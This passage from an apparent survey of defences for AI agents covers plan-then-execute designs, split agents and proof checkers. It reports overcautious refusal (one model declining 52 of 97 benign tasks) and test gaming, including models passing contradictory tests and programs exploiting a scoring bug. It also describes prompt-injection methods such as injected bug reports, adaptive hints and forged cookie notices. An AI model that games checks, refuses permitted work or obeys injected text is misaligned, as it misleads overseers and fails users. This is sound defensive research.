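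Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two agents that choose each action after looking at the site. Task scores cover 581 WebArena tasks, and attack rates come from a separate benchmark called WASP:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 s |
| Step by step, with browser and functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 s |
| Step by step, with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 s |

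Baya completed more tasks than an undefended agent with the same functions, so fixing the program in advance didn't reduce usefulness on these sites. Part of its lead may come from writing code, since a program can loop through a hundred pages of products, while the other agents had to stop after 30 steps. Still, the result suggests that much of CaMeL-NOVA's difficulty comes from being limited to clicks.

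This solution is hard to scale. GitLab, one of the four sites, has 1,028 operations in its programming interface, and somebody would have to prepare and maintain such an interface for every site an agent uses. A model could help with this work, but Piet and colleagues warn that it would read live pages in the process. An attacker's text could then corrupt a function that every later task relies on.

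Baya also can't handle a request to do whatever the boss's email says, and WebArena has no tasks of that kind. Baya doesn't prevent a misleading review from influencing which product the agent buys, either.

Studies of web agents that plan in advance for reasons other than security have mixed results. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) used 158 WebArena tasks that agents without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts. A planner wrote a fixed plan, and a second model carried it out. Because that model read the pages as it worked, the arrangement offers no protection against injection. With two of the three models, a fixed plan made success more repeatable than planning anew at every step, but no arrangement succeeded in more than 6% of attempts.

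*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) found that an agent with a full plan stopped early more often and reached a final answer less often than one that worked step by step. It recommends full plans for uniform sites with rigid rules, and step-by-step work for sites that change or that reveal information gradually.

### Fixing a bug without reading the bug report

A shell command is easier to read than a click, but its effect may be hard to tell from its text. The command `make test` runs whatever the project's files specify, and a coding agent has often just edited those files, so a policy that allows this command may allow almost anything.

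A plan written in advance is also a poor fit for debugging. The agent has to run something, look at the failure and decide what to try next. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, therefore let untrusted text influence every step, but only through very short messages. They divide the work between two agents:

- The Explore Agent reads the bug report, which a stranger may have written. It can't run commands.
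- The Safe Agent runs commands and edits the code. It never receives the bug report.

Before each step, the Explore Agent can send a hint of up to 100 characters. It can see everything the Safe Agent has done so far, so it can send only what is missing for the next decision instead of summarising the whole report. A model screens each hint for signs of injection, and the Safe Agent's instructions describe hints as background information that it shouldn't obey.

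Hu and colleagues tested this on 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problems in public software projects, after adding an injection to each report. They didn't run CaMeL on these bugs, but they did compare it with Twin Agent on AgentDojo, where they allowed hints of 200 characters:

| Benchmark and model | System | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
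| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | Two agents, no hints | 0% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

Twin Agent fixed only three more bugs on SWE-bench than the undefended agent, so the two are effectively equal. The score of zero without hints is unsurprising, because nobody had told the agent with the shell what was wrong. CaMeL would have scored somewhat higher on AgentDojo if Hu and colleagues had allowed it the usual ten attempts at writing a working program instead of three.

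A 100-character hint may also help more on SWE-bench Lite than it would in a private project. The benchmark draws on popular packages such as Django and Matplotlib, and GPT-5.2's training data may include the published fixes.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a stricter way to pass on a bug report. A planner proposes three fixes, and the agent with the shell receives the best one along with a structured record of the problem. Hu and colleagues chose free text instead, arguing that it is difficult to design a fixed format that always has room for the relevant details.

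Free text can carry far more information than the answers in Trident. A 100-character string drawn from the 95 printable characters can hold up to 657 bits, while Trident's median runs on ReplanInject used 19 to 26 bits of influence in total. Twin Agent can also send a new hint at every step. Its security therefore depends on the assumption that short injections rarely work on strong models, and Hu and colleagues say it offers no formal guarantee.

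Hu and colleagues tested that assumption with attacks designed for Twin Agent. The attacker could reliably make the Explore Agent pass on a chosen hint, and in 57 of 232 runs at least one such hint got through the screening. The Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 runs (4.7%). When the researchers repeated those 11 cases five times each, none of the attacks succeeded, so they attribute the earlier successes to chance. That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who can file many bug reports can try many times.

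Twin Agent also treats the repository as trusted. The Safe Agent reads its files directly, and both agents receive the output of every command. In the example from Bouras and colleagues, the false instruction to replace a signing key came from the output of a test. Twin Agent would pass such text to the Safe Agent without applying the length limit or the screening.

### What remains of the split once the code runs

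A monitor outside the shell can control whether a script starts, but not what it does afterwards. Splitting the agent in two, as Twin Agent does, limits who can influence the script but doesn't reduce the script's permissions.

CaMeL and Baya run code written by a model too, but their programs can affect the outside world only through named functions. Baya's programs can use Python for sorting and arithmetic but can't open their own network connections. CaMeL's interpreter can refuse a single call halfway through a program. A system can therefore run a model's code and still keep proposing separate from deciding, if every effect has to go through a call that a monitor can recognise. An ordinary shell doesn't meet this condition, because any program on the machine is another way to affect the outside world.

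A coding agent that works in a shell needs limits set from outside the shell. A sandbox can block the network, and scoped permissions like those in CapScope can stop the agent that runs the tests from editing the source. Within those limits, the agent can still make any change to the files it has to repair.

However, the finished repair can remain a proposal if the agent works on a copy of the project. Its changes then reach users only when someone merges them, so a bad change has to get past a reviewer or the project's tests. The separation between proposing and deciding should therefore be enforced at the project's boundary, which works only if the agent can't bypass it. That boundary failed at PocketOS.

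### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly use teams of agents in which one, the orchestrator, divides a job among specialists. The orchestrator uses each specialist as a tool but instructs it in ordinary language, so a message can lead to any action the specialist is able to take.

Running CaMeL inside each agent isn't enough, because one agent can put untrusted data into its instructions to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* proves that in any team of two or more agents, some user request will make an agent's instructions depend on untrusted data, provided that at least one tool returns such data and agents can use the results of one call in the next. If the agent that reads the data has a specialist below it, it can include the data in an instruction to that specialist. Otherwise it returns the data to the agent above, which can include it in its next instruction.

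The paper's solution, published in October 2026, is an extension called multi-CaMeL. Each request from one agent to another has two parts, a message and a set of named values. The receiving planner reads the message but never sees the values, because its program fetches them only while running. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. CaMeL's tags travel with the values, so a policy could apply across the whole team, although the tests used no policies.

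In one test, a user wanted to send Dora feedback on her website, which contained a prompt injection. With separate CaMeL agents, the orchestrator copied the website's text into its instructions to the Slack agent, whose planner then added a message to someone else. With multi-CaMeL, the Slack agent received only an instruction to send the provided content to the provided recipient.

The researchers tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and none with multi-CaMeL. All the successful attacks on separate CaMeL agents came from text that passed from one agent to another.

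They measured usefulness on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. One of these asks which sensors on a particular chiller could reveal that its compressor is overheating. An orchestrator shares the work among four specialists, and a language model judges the result. The researchers removed 29 of the 141 tasks because the data they called for didn't exist, which left 112:

| Model | No CaMeL | Separate CaMeL agents | Multi-CaMeL |
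|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

On average, separate CaMeL agents completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks than unprotected ones, and multi-CaMeL lost another 3.2 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from CaMeL itself, not from the extra rule about messages. Each score has a margin of error of 6 to 9 points, so most of the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance.

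The paper finds that stronger models tend to lose fewer points with multi-CaMeL, though five models are too few to establish much of a trend. GPT-5.5 lost 8 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 37.5, but Claude Fable 5, which scored highest without CaMeL, lost 20.5.

The extra rule reduced task completion more on the team version of AgentDojo. GPT-5.5 completed 86.6% of tasks without CaMeL, 73.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 66.0% with multi-CaMeL. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 78.4%, 38.1% and 24.7%. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even when there was no attack, perhaps because the benchmark resembles a security test. On the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

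As with single agents, most failures occurred because the planner wrote its program before it could know what the data would require. In teams, a specialist that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates also sometimes returned data for a different machine or period. The orchestrator's program was written before that answer arrived, so it could continue as if the data were correct. An agent that reads each answer before choosing its next step could notice the substitution.

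Multi-CaMeL's guarantee also depends on the interpreter's record of where values came from. This record can miss untrusted data that influenced a value only through a condition, a flaw inherited from CaMeL. The guarantee covers only teams in which every specialist reports to a single agent above it. Agents that share a memory or write to one another freely may have no clear boundary where an interpreter could separate instructions from data.

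## Proposals that a program can check for correctness or safety

In the maintenance tests of multi-CaMeL, a specialist agent sometimes returned data for the wrong machine, and the orchestrator's program kept running. A reference monitor enforcing an access policy wouldn't have prevented this, because it checks only whether an action is permitted, and reading one machine's data is as permissible as reading another's.

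For some kinds of work, a program called a checker can also judge whether the content of a proposal is correct, or at least safe. With a good checker, even a very unreliable model can be useful.

### Soundness, completeness and repeated attempts

A checker is sound if every proposal it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct proposal. Neither property is much use alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

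Suppose a model's proposals are correct 20% of the time, each attempt is independent of the others, and the system stops at the first proposal the checker accepts. With a sound and complete checker, the chance of success within n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 89% for 10 attempts and 98.8% for 20. Weaker checkers give these results within 20 attempts:

| Checker | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
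|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | 98.8% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Sound, but rejects half of the correct proposals | 87.8% | 0% | 12.2% |
| Complete, but accepts 5% of the wrong proposals | 83.0% | 16.6% | 0.4% |

An incomplete checker mostly costs time, since 40 attempts would raise the 87.8% to 98.5%. More attempts don't repair an unsound one. If p is the share of proposals that are correct and f is the share of wrong ones that the checker accepts, then the share of accepted proposals that are wrong is

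(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

If a model is right 20% of the time and the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, one in six accepted answers is wrong. On a harder task where the model is right only 1% of the time, 83% of accepted answers are wrong. So a slightly unsound checker does the most harm on the hardest problems, where people are least able to spot the mistake.

Assuming that attempts are independent is optimistic. A model might average 20% because it solves half of the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the other half. More attempts could then raise the share of tasks it solves to at most 50%.

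A sound checker also makes it less important to control what the model reads, because it accepts only correct proposals, even if an attacker influenced them. The designs in earlier sections lose much of their usefulness by hiding untrusted text from the planner. With a checker, an injection can still waste attempts, and it can leak secrets if the model has some other way to send them out.

### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

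Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. Lean, the language in which Trident's researchers checked their theorem, uses a small program called the kernel to accept or reject proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. If A implies B and B implies C have already been proved, a proof that A implies C is a function that takes a proof of A, applies the first result to get a proof of B, and applies the second to get a proof of C. Lean's kernel checks that each step receives an object of the type it needs and that the final result has the type given in the theorem, and it rejects the proof if either check fails. According to *What is the kernel?*, the kernel contains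 little beyond a representation of expressions and definitions, the operations for working out and comparing types, and the rules for defining new types.

Everything in Lean outside the kernel is untrusted, including the tools that help people write proofs and any AI that uses them. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes this as untrusted proof search over a tiny trusted base. Lean also writes out each finished proof as an object that another program can check later, so nobody has to rely on a single kernel.

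This is the proposing arrangement in a very pure form. The model can try anything, and the code that decides doesn't interpret its explanations.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly ½, apart from a known series of exceptions. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude. It consists of 175,187 files of Lean code, with about 17 million lines.

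Nobody could have read that much by the next day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

1. The statement is the right one. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained it, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people had confirmed.
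3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. They worked from an exported copy that can't run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

Checking the proof took far less effort than a human referee would have needed. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes. A checker called con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

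Sutherland also ran into incompleteness in the checkers. Older versions of two checkers could not check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. A third stopped at its step limit on five files and accepted them with a higher limit. These failures didn't cast doubt on the proof because they came from the checkers' limits, not from errors found in the proof.

Checking the proof doesn't show why it works, though. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide published on 22 November, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. Mathematicians therefore had a correct proof before they had a readable explanation of it, which wouldn't have been possible if a person had needed to follow the argument before it was accepted.

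### A false proof that passed

A checker's soundness depends on its code, which can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof, written with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of one kind of definition, and the disproof exploited this gap. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug.

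Some people suggested restricting the programming features that the proof had used to reach the kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, rejected this because an attacker could avoid those features by writing the compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself, however they reach it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation similarly requires a system to check every access.

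Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a more pessimistic lesson. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares using such a checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. De Moura reports that within days an AI specialised in cybersecurity found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The AI was deliberately searching for bugs, so its findings don't quite answer Paulson's point, but they do suggest that it is much harder to get a false proof past two kernels than past one.

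A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is sound. The checker con-leche comes with such a proof, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof guarantees that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, and so can't contain a contradiction unless set theory does. A fault in the compiler could still break this guarantee, so the developers also translated con-leche into another programming language, Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same fault.

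This work responds to the worry that an AI might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem. Breitner, who supervised con-leche's development, had not yet seen an agent try this without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

### Searching with a score

For many problems, a program can measure how good an answer is even when there is no proof to check. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues give the example of building a graph (points joined by edges) with 50 points and as many edges as possible, but no triangles or loops of four edges. Code can easily check a graph against both rules and count its edges, but the count doesn't show whether a better graph exists.

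AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for answers of this kind. As Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, it repeats a short cycle:

1. It starts with a few simple programs that attempt the problem.
2. A language model receives some of the better programs and writes altered versions.
3. An evaluator, which is ordinary deterministic code, runs each new program and gives it a score.
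4. The programs with higher scores become the starting point for the next round.

For hard problems, each program searches for the answer instead of producing it directly. It has a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to find the best object it can. A single slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. On one of the easier problems, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Both results fit the expectation that more attempts can make up for a low success rate only if that rate is above zero.

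A score also rewards partial progress, which a yes-or-no verdict can't, so each round can build on the last. But the method depends on partial progress showing up in the score. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when the score didn't rise smoothly towards a good answer.

Some systems combine the two kinds of check. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a search for faster code that works on encrypted data. Each round keeps only correct programs with high scores. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a general construction for a geometric problem, a second AI system to prove that it works, and a third to write the proof in Lean. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) pairs teams of agents with formal verification to improve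 quantum algorithms for modelling chemistry and fusion energy.

Newer systems also give the proposer more freedom. AlphaEvolve and its early imitators normally generate each candidate in a single request, and the model can't run anything itself. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a persistent agent designs and runs its own experiments before it submits a program for scoring. *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), which searches for faster ways to calculate particle collisions, lets a coding agent change a whole repository but gives it no write access to the tests or scoring code. A proposer can evidently experiment freely without controlling how its work is judged.

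### Plans that a program can simulate

Planning was an early test of the same approach. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't reliably plan or check their own plans, and proposed a framework called LLM-Modulo, in which the model writes a complete plan and outside checkers test it. If the checkers find a fault, such as a step whose preconditions don't hold, they report it and the model tries again.

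Researchers tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a program that simulates each plan, the model solved 82% of the puzzles, and 70% in a similar test about delivering packages. When the researchers replaced the familiar words in Blocks World with unrelated ones, it solved only about 10%. The checker worked as well as before, but the model rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan.

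The view that models can't plan had to be revised later in 2024, when Valmeekam and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocks World puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones without any checker. But when given puzzles with no solution, it still wrote out a full and necessarily wrong plan 54% of the time. A simulator would have rejected all of those plans using little computation. Models have improved a great deal since then.

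An office assistant's plans are harder to simulate, because nobody has a complete description of what each action does. Nikolaou and colleagues apply the idea to agents with a more limited check on CaMeL's programs. The check can show that a plan never cuts a computer off from the network without approval, but not that cutting it off was the right response.

### Overriding an unsafe controller

In control engineering, too, a program can often check whether a command is safe but not whether it is the best one. In a technique called run-time assurance, a complicated, unverified controller proposes commands, and a simple monitor passes them on as long as a trusted fallback controller could still prevent an accident afterwards. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

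For example, a warehouse robot that moves at up to 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs v²/2a = 2 metres to stop from full speed. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. The monitor therefore lets the robot continue at full speed only if the nearest obstacle is at least 2.2 metres away, and otherwise applies the brakes.

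The guarantee follows by induction. The robot starts with room to stop. Whenever the monitor allows a command, the robot will still have room to stop at the next check, whatever the controller does in between. So the robot always has room to stop, even if the controller is faulty or an attacker has taken it over, provided that the sensors and brakes work as described and the obstacles stay where they are.

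Caution makes the robot less useful here as well. If the engineers allow for a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 4.2 metres, and the monitor will stop it unnecessarily in many places where the floor is dry. The guarantee also covers only collisions, so a robot can satisfy it without doing any useful work.

The US Air Force has used a system like this on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has lost consciousness in a hard turn, the system rolls it upright, pulls it up and then returns control. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. The system's designers gave avoiding interference with the pilot priority over preventing every crash, because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting deliberate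 low flying.

Software agents can use the same method only where a fallback exists. For many actions, the fallback is to refuse, because an unsent email does no immediate harm. For others, it is the ability to undo the action, as with Railway's delay on deletions. An email that has already gone out or a payment the recipient has spent has no comparable fallback.

### Proving the wrong statement

A checker tests only the statement it is given. The Lean Language Reference notes in *Validating a Lean Proof* that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one people intended.

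Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b, c and n when n is at least 3. The statement looks right if it is written in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can be proved, and the proof will pass Lean's check.

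OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together, is mathematically well defined, solving a famous open problem. A computer could settle whether the proof was valid, so the hard question, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A committee of five experts examined the proof and wrote stronger tests, which it passed. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited earlier work, which a proof checker can't detect.

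The amount of reading this takes varies widely. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in two lines of Lean, using definitions that experts had already vetted. Xena cites an announced proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the successful proof was the best evidence that the statement was right.

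In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean theorems. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 (13%), the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily have assumed so.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the proof written in English. It also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that this problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The Lean theorem is as certain as before, but the English argument needs its own review, and no program can reliably compare English proofs with Lean proofs in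 every case. People can still settle individual cases, as the Yang–Mills committee did.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Outside mathematics, the usual checker is a set of tests, which samples a program's behaviour without proving it correct. Most test suites would accept some incorrect programs, and a model that makes thousands of attempts will tend to find them.

AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluator, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use it, found that some candidate programs still raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the scoring code mishandled. The experts in the study worked for months to discover the hidden constraints that would lead the search to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues reported preparing each problem in only a few hours, perhaps because a well-posed mathematical question leaves fewer constraints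 unstated.

A score can also mislead when nothing has gamed it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state. As the search went on, the designs became more complicated and their scores rose, but they improved less on separate test data than those scores suggested. Testing on data that the search never uses reveals this kind of failure.

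In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured how often models deliberately violate instructions to pass tests. They altered the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so no program could follow the instructions and pass. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks. The tasks were designed to tempt a model, so the figure isn't a rate for ordinary programming. But it shows that passing a test may be weak evidence that a program is correct when the model can see the test and is trying to pass it.

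These failures matter more when a system merges whatever passes the tests without human review, because a programmer who reads the code may notice that it handles only the tested cases.

### Work that has no checker

A checker needs a definition of "correct" that code can evaluate, and many requests to language models have no such definition. If someone asks whether to change jobs, no program can test the answer. A medical diagnosis can be right or wrong, but it may take months to find out which, and by then the patient has acted on it.

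Code can still check parts of such work. It can confirm that a quotation appears in the cited document or that a suggested dose is within the approved range. For the supplier that failed its safety audit, a program could compare the model's summary with the result field in the audit record, if the record has one, but it couldn't detect whether the summary had left out a paragraph that would have changed the manager's mind.

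Partial checks guarantee only the property they test. A report with accurate quotations can still reach a false conclusion. Generating twenty versions of the report helps only if someone can tell which one is right.

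## Whether the arrangement holds for more capable agents

Where no checker exists, code can't verify a model's conclusions, but it can still limit what an agent does with them. Many experiments on these limits used models from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved quickly since. More capable models could lose less usefulness under the limits because they plan better, or could make the limits unnecessary because they resist attacks unaided. But the limits could also prevent too much useful work to be worth keeping, or become too weak to be effective.

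### Better planners and the tasks they still can't plan

The hopeful argument is that the gap between a restricted agent and an unrestricted one should shrink over time. This follows if planners that can't read the data fail when something happens that they didn't plan for, and if more capable models foresee more.

Research on agents that operate computers through their screens supports this. An agent could face an effectively unlimited number of screens, but Foerster and colleagues argue that only a few things are likely to have happened at any one step, and that a good planner can write a response to each. In their tests, the choice of planner mattered far more than the choice of model that read the screen. Some of the improvement doesn't need a better model. Nearly every browser task involves closing cookie notices, checking whether a browser is already open and recovering from failed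 clicks, so Foerster's team put these routines into the planner's standing instructions. This made the planner more useful without weakening control-flow integrity.

The first premise fails when the plan depends on the content. On ReplanInject, replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely raised CaMeL's score. About half of CaMeL's failures with GPT-4.1 were policy refusals, which foresight can't prevent.

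A defender of fixed plans could reply that a strong planner doesn't need to know what is on a to-do list. It could write a loop that has the quarantined model sort each item into one of 50 kinds, then runs a prepared routine for that kind. Suppose the routines cover a share c of the items people write, and the items are independent. The program then finishes a list of k items with probability cᵏ. For five items, that is 59% if c is 0.9 and 95% if c is 0.99. A modest improvement in planning could therefore turn an agent that often fails into one that usually succeeds.

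The reply is right about planning, but it moves the difficulty to the policy. Each routine in the loop runs because text written by someone else selected it. A strict policy will refuse the consequential routines, while a looser one lets an attacker choose from the 50. An attacker can also foresee the steps that make a plan work. Closing a cookie notice is so predictable that Foerster and colleagues could prepare a false notice in advance, even on a page that the agent would reach only later.

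Skill at writing programs does have one lasting advantage, because a model that can write long, correct programs could avoid some refusals that would stop a step-by-step planner. In a program, a condition's influence can end where its branch ends, so later lines may keep a trusted label. *Trident* points out that a planner that decides again after every observation never reaches such an end, so all its later actions would have to inherit the untrusted label.

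Losses from clumsy planning will probably keep shrinking, although the tests on teams of agents suggest that progress will be uneven. Better planning will not remove the refusals that a policy is meant to produce.

### Models that resist injection by themselves

If models stop following planted instructions, a design that keeps those instructions away from the planner adds very little protection and still stops the agent from completing many tasks. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5. On ReplanInject, 12.9% of attacks succeeded, but the undefended agent still completed 58.9% of the attacked runs, compared with 8.8% for CaMeL.

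Bhattarai and Vu say the most common objection to their position is that better-trained models won't need code to decide for them. They reject it because training can't give a model proof of where a passage came from, so even a model with perfect intentions might follow a forged instruction while trying to help.

Bhattarai and Vu compare this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data through separate channels, without making databases better at recognising suspicious text. Bhattarai and Vu add that even a 5% success rate for attacks is too high when a single success can leak a company's credentials.

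As with guard models, this rules out a guarantee, but a well-trained model could still be a good bet.

Whether a guarantee is worth buying depends on what it costs. Let q be the share of runs that contain an attack, a the share of those attacks that succeed without the restriction, and L the loss from a successful attack. Let v be the value of a completed task and d the share of tasks that the restriction loses. If the restriction stops every attack, it pays for itself when

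q · a · L > d · v.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ReplanInject, a is 0.129 and CaMeL's d is 0.80. If one run in a thousand contains an attack, L has to exceed about 6,200 times v. For errands worth $5 each, a successful attack would have to cost more than $31,000. The theft of a customer database might cost that much, but most misdirected emails wouldn't.

AgentCap, the system that issues a signed token for each call, lost only 7.2 points of utility on AgentDojo and reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero. By the same calculation, it is worth using once a successful attack costs about 220 times v, or $1,100. These amounts are only illustrations, because the benchmarks and models differ and the attack frequency is invented. If attacks succeed a tenth as often against the next generation of models, each threshold rises tenfold. Better resistance therefore weakens the case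 for restrictions that lose a lot of utility long before it weakens the case for those that lose little.

The calculation also leaves out repeated attempts. Injected instructions succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 0.2% of cases. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a message once will often refuse it again, but an attacker who finds a message that works can send it to everyone. Attacks that use false data instead of instructions succeed far more often.

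Resisting injection doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes either, such as the one at PocketOS, which involved no attack. Bhattarai and Vu note that if each agent in a chain is right 94.3% of the time, a chain of n agents is right only 0.943ⁿ of the time, or about 56% for ten agents. Raising each agent's rate to 99% brings a chain of ten to 90%, but people give more capable agents longer jobs, and a chain of a hundred would succeed only 37% of the time. A monitor can't correct such errors, but it can block forbidden actions that result from them.

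### Systems that act and systems that only advise

People were debating whether AI should act at all long before language models could use tools. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, for neglecting a design that Holden Karnofsky thought was safer. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, preferred programs he called tools to those he called agents. Both calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent takes the action itself. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

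In most software, the code that calculates is separate from the code that executes, so developers can leave out the code that executes. Karnofsky expected a very capable tool to be "extraordinarily useful" and far safer than an agent. He also allowed for gradual delegation. A tool might at first only recommend collecting more data, and its developers could later remove human review from particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked.

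Holden's critics doubted that tool AI would stay distinct from agents. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* classes such a tool as a planning oracle, a system that answers questions about what to do. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one commenter argued that a faulty tool would mostly go wrong in the same ways as a faulty agent. Another pointed out that the greatest benefits would come from plans too complicated for users to understand, which users would carry out anyway. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan uses all the owner's resources, including the AI itself, so a tool might recommend that its owner let it act.

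A system administrator in the same discussion described how a program can move from proposing to deciding without any such recommendation. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, turned these doubts into an argument about competition, with two main parts:

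- **Speed.** If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, then making everything else faster can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/h. If they account for half, the process can never run more than twice as fast. People can also make the results worse. In chess matches that paired humans with computers, human judgement helped at first, but by around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.
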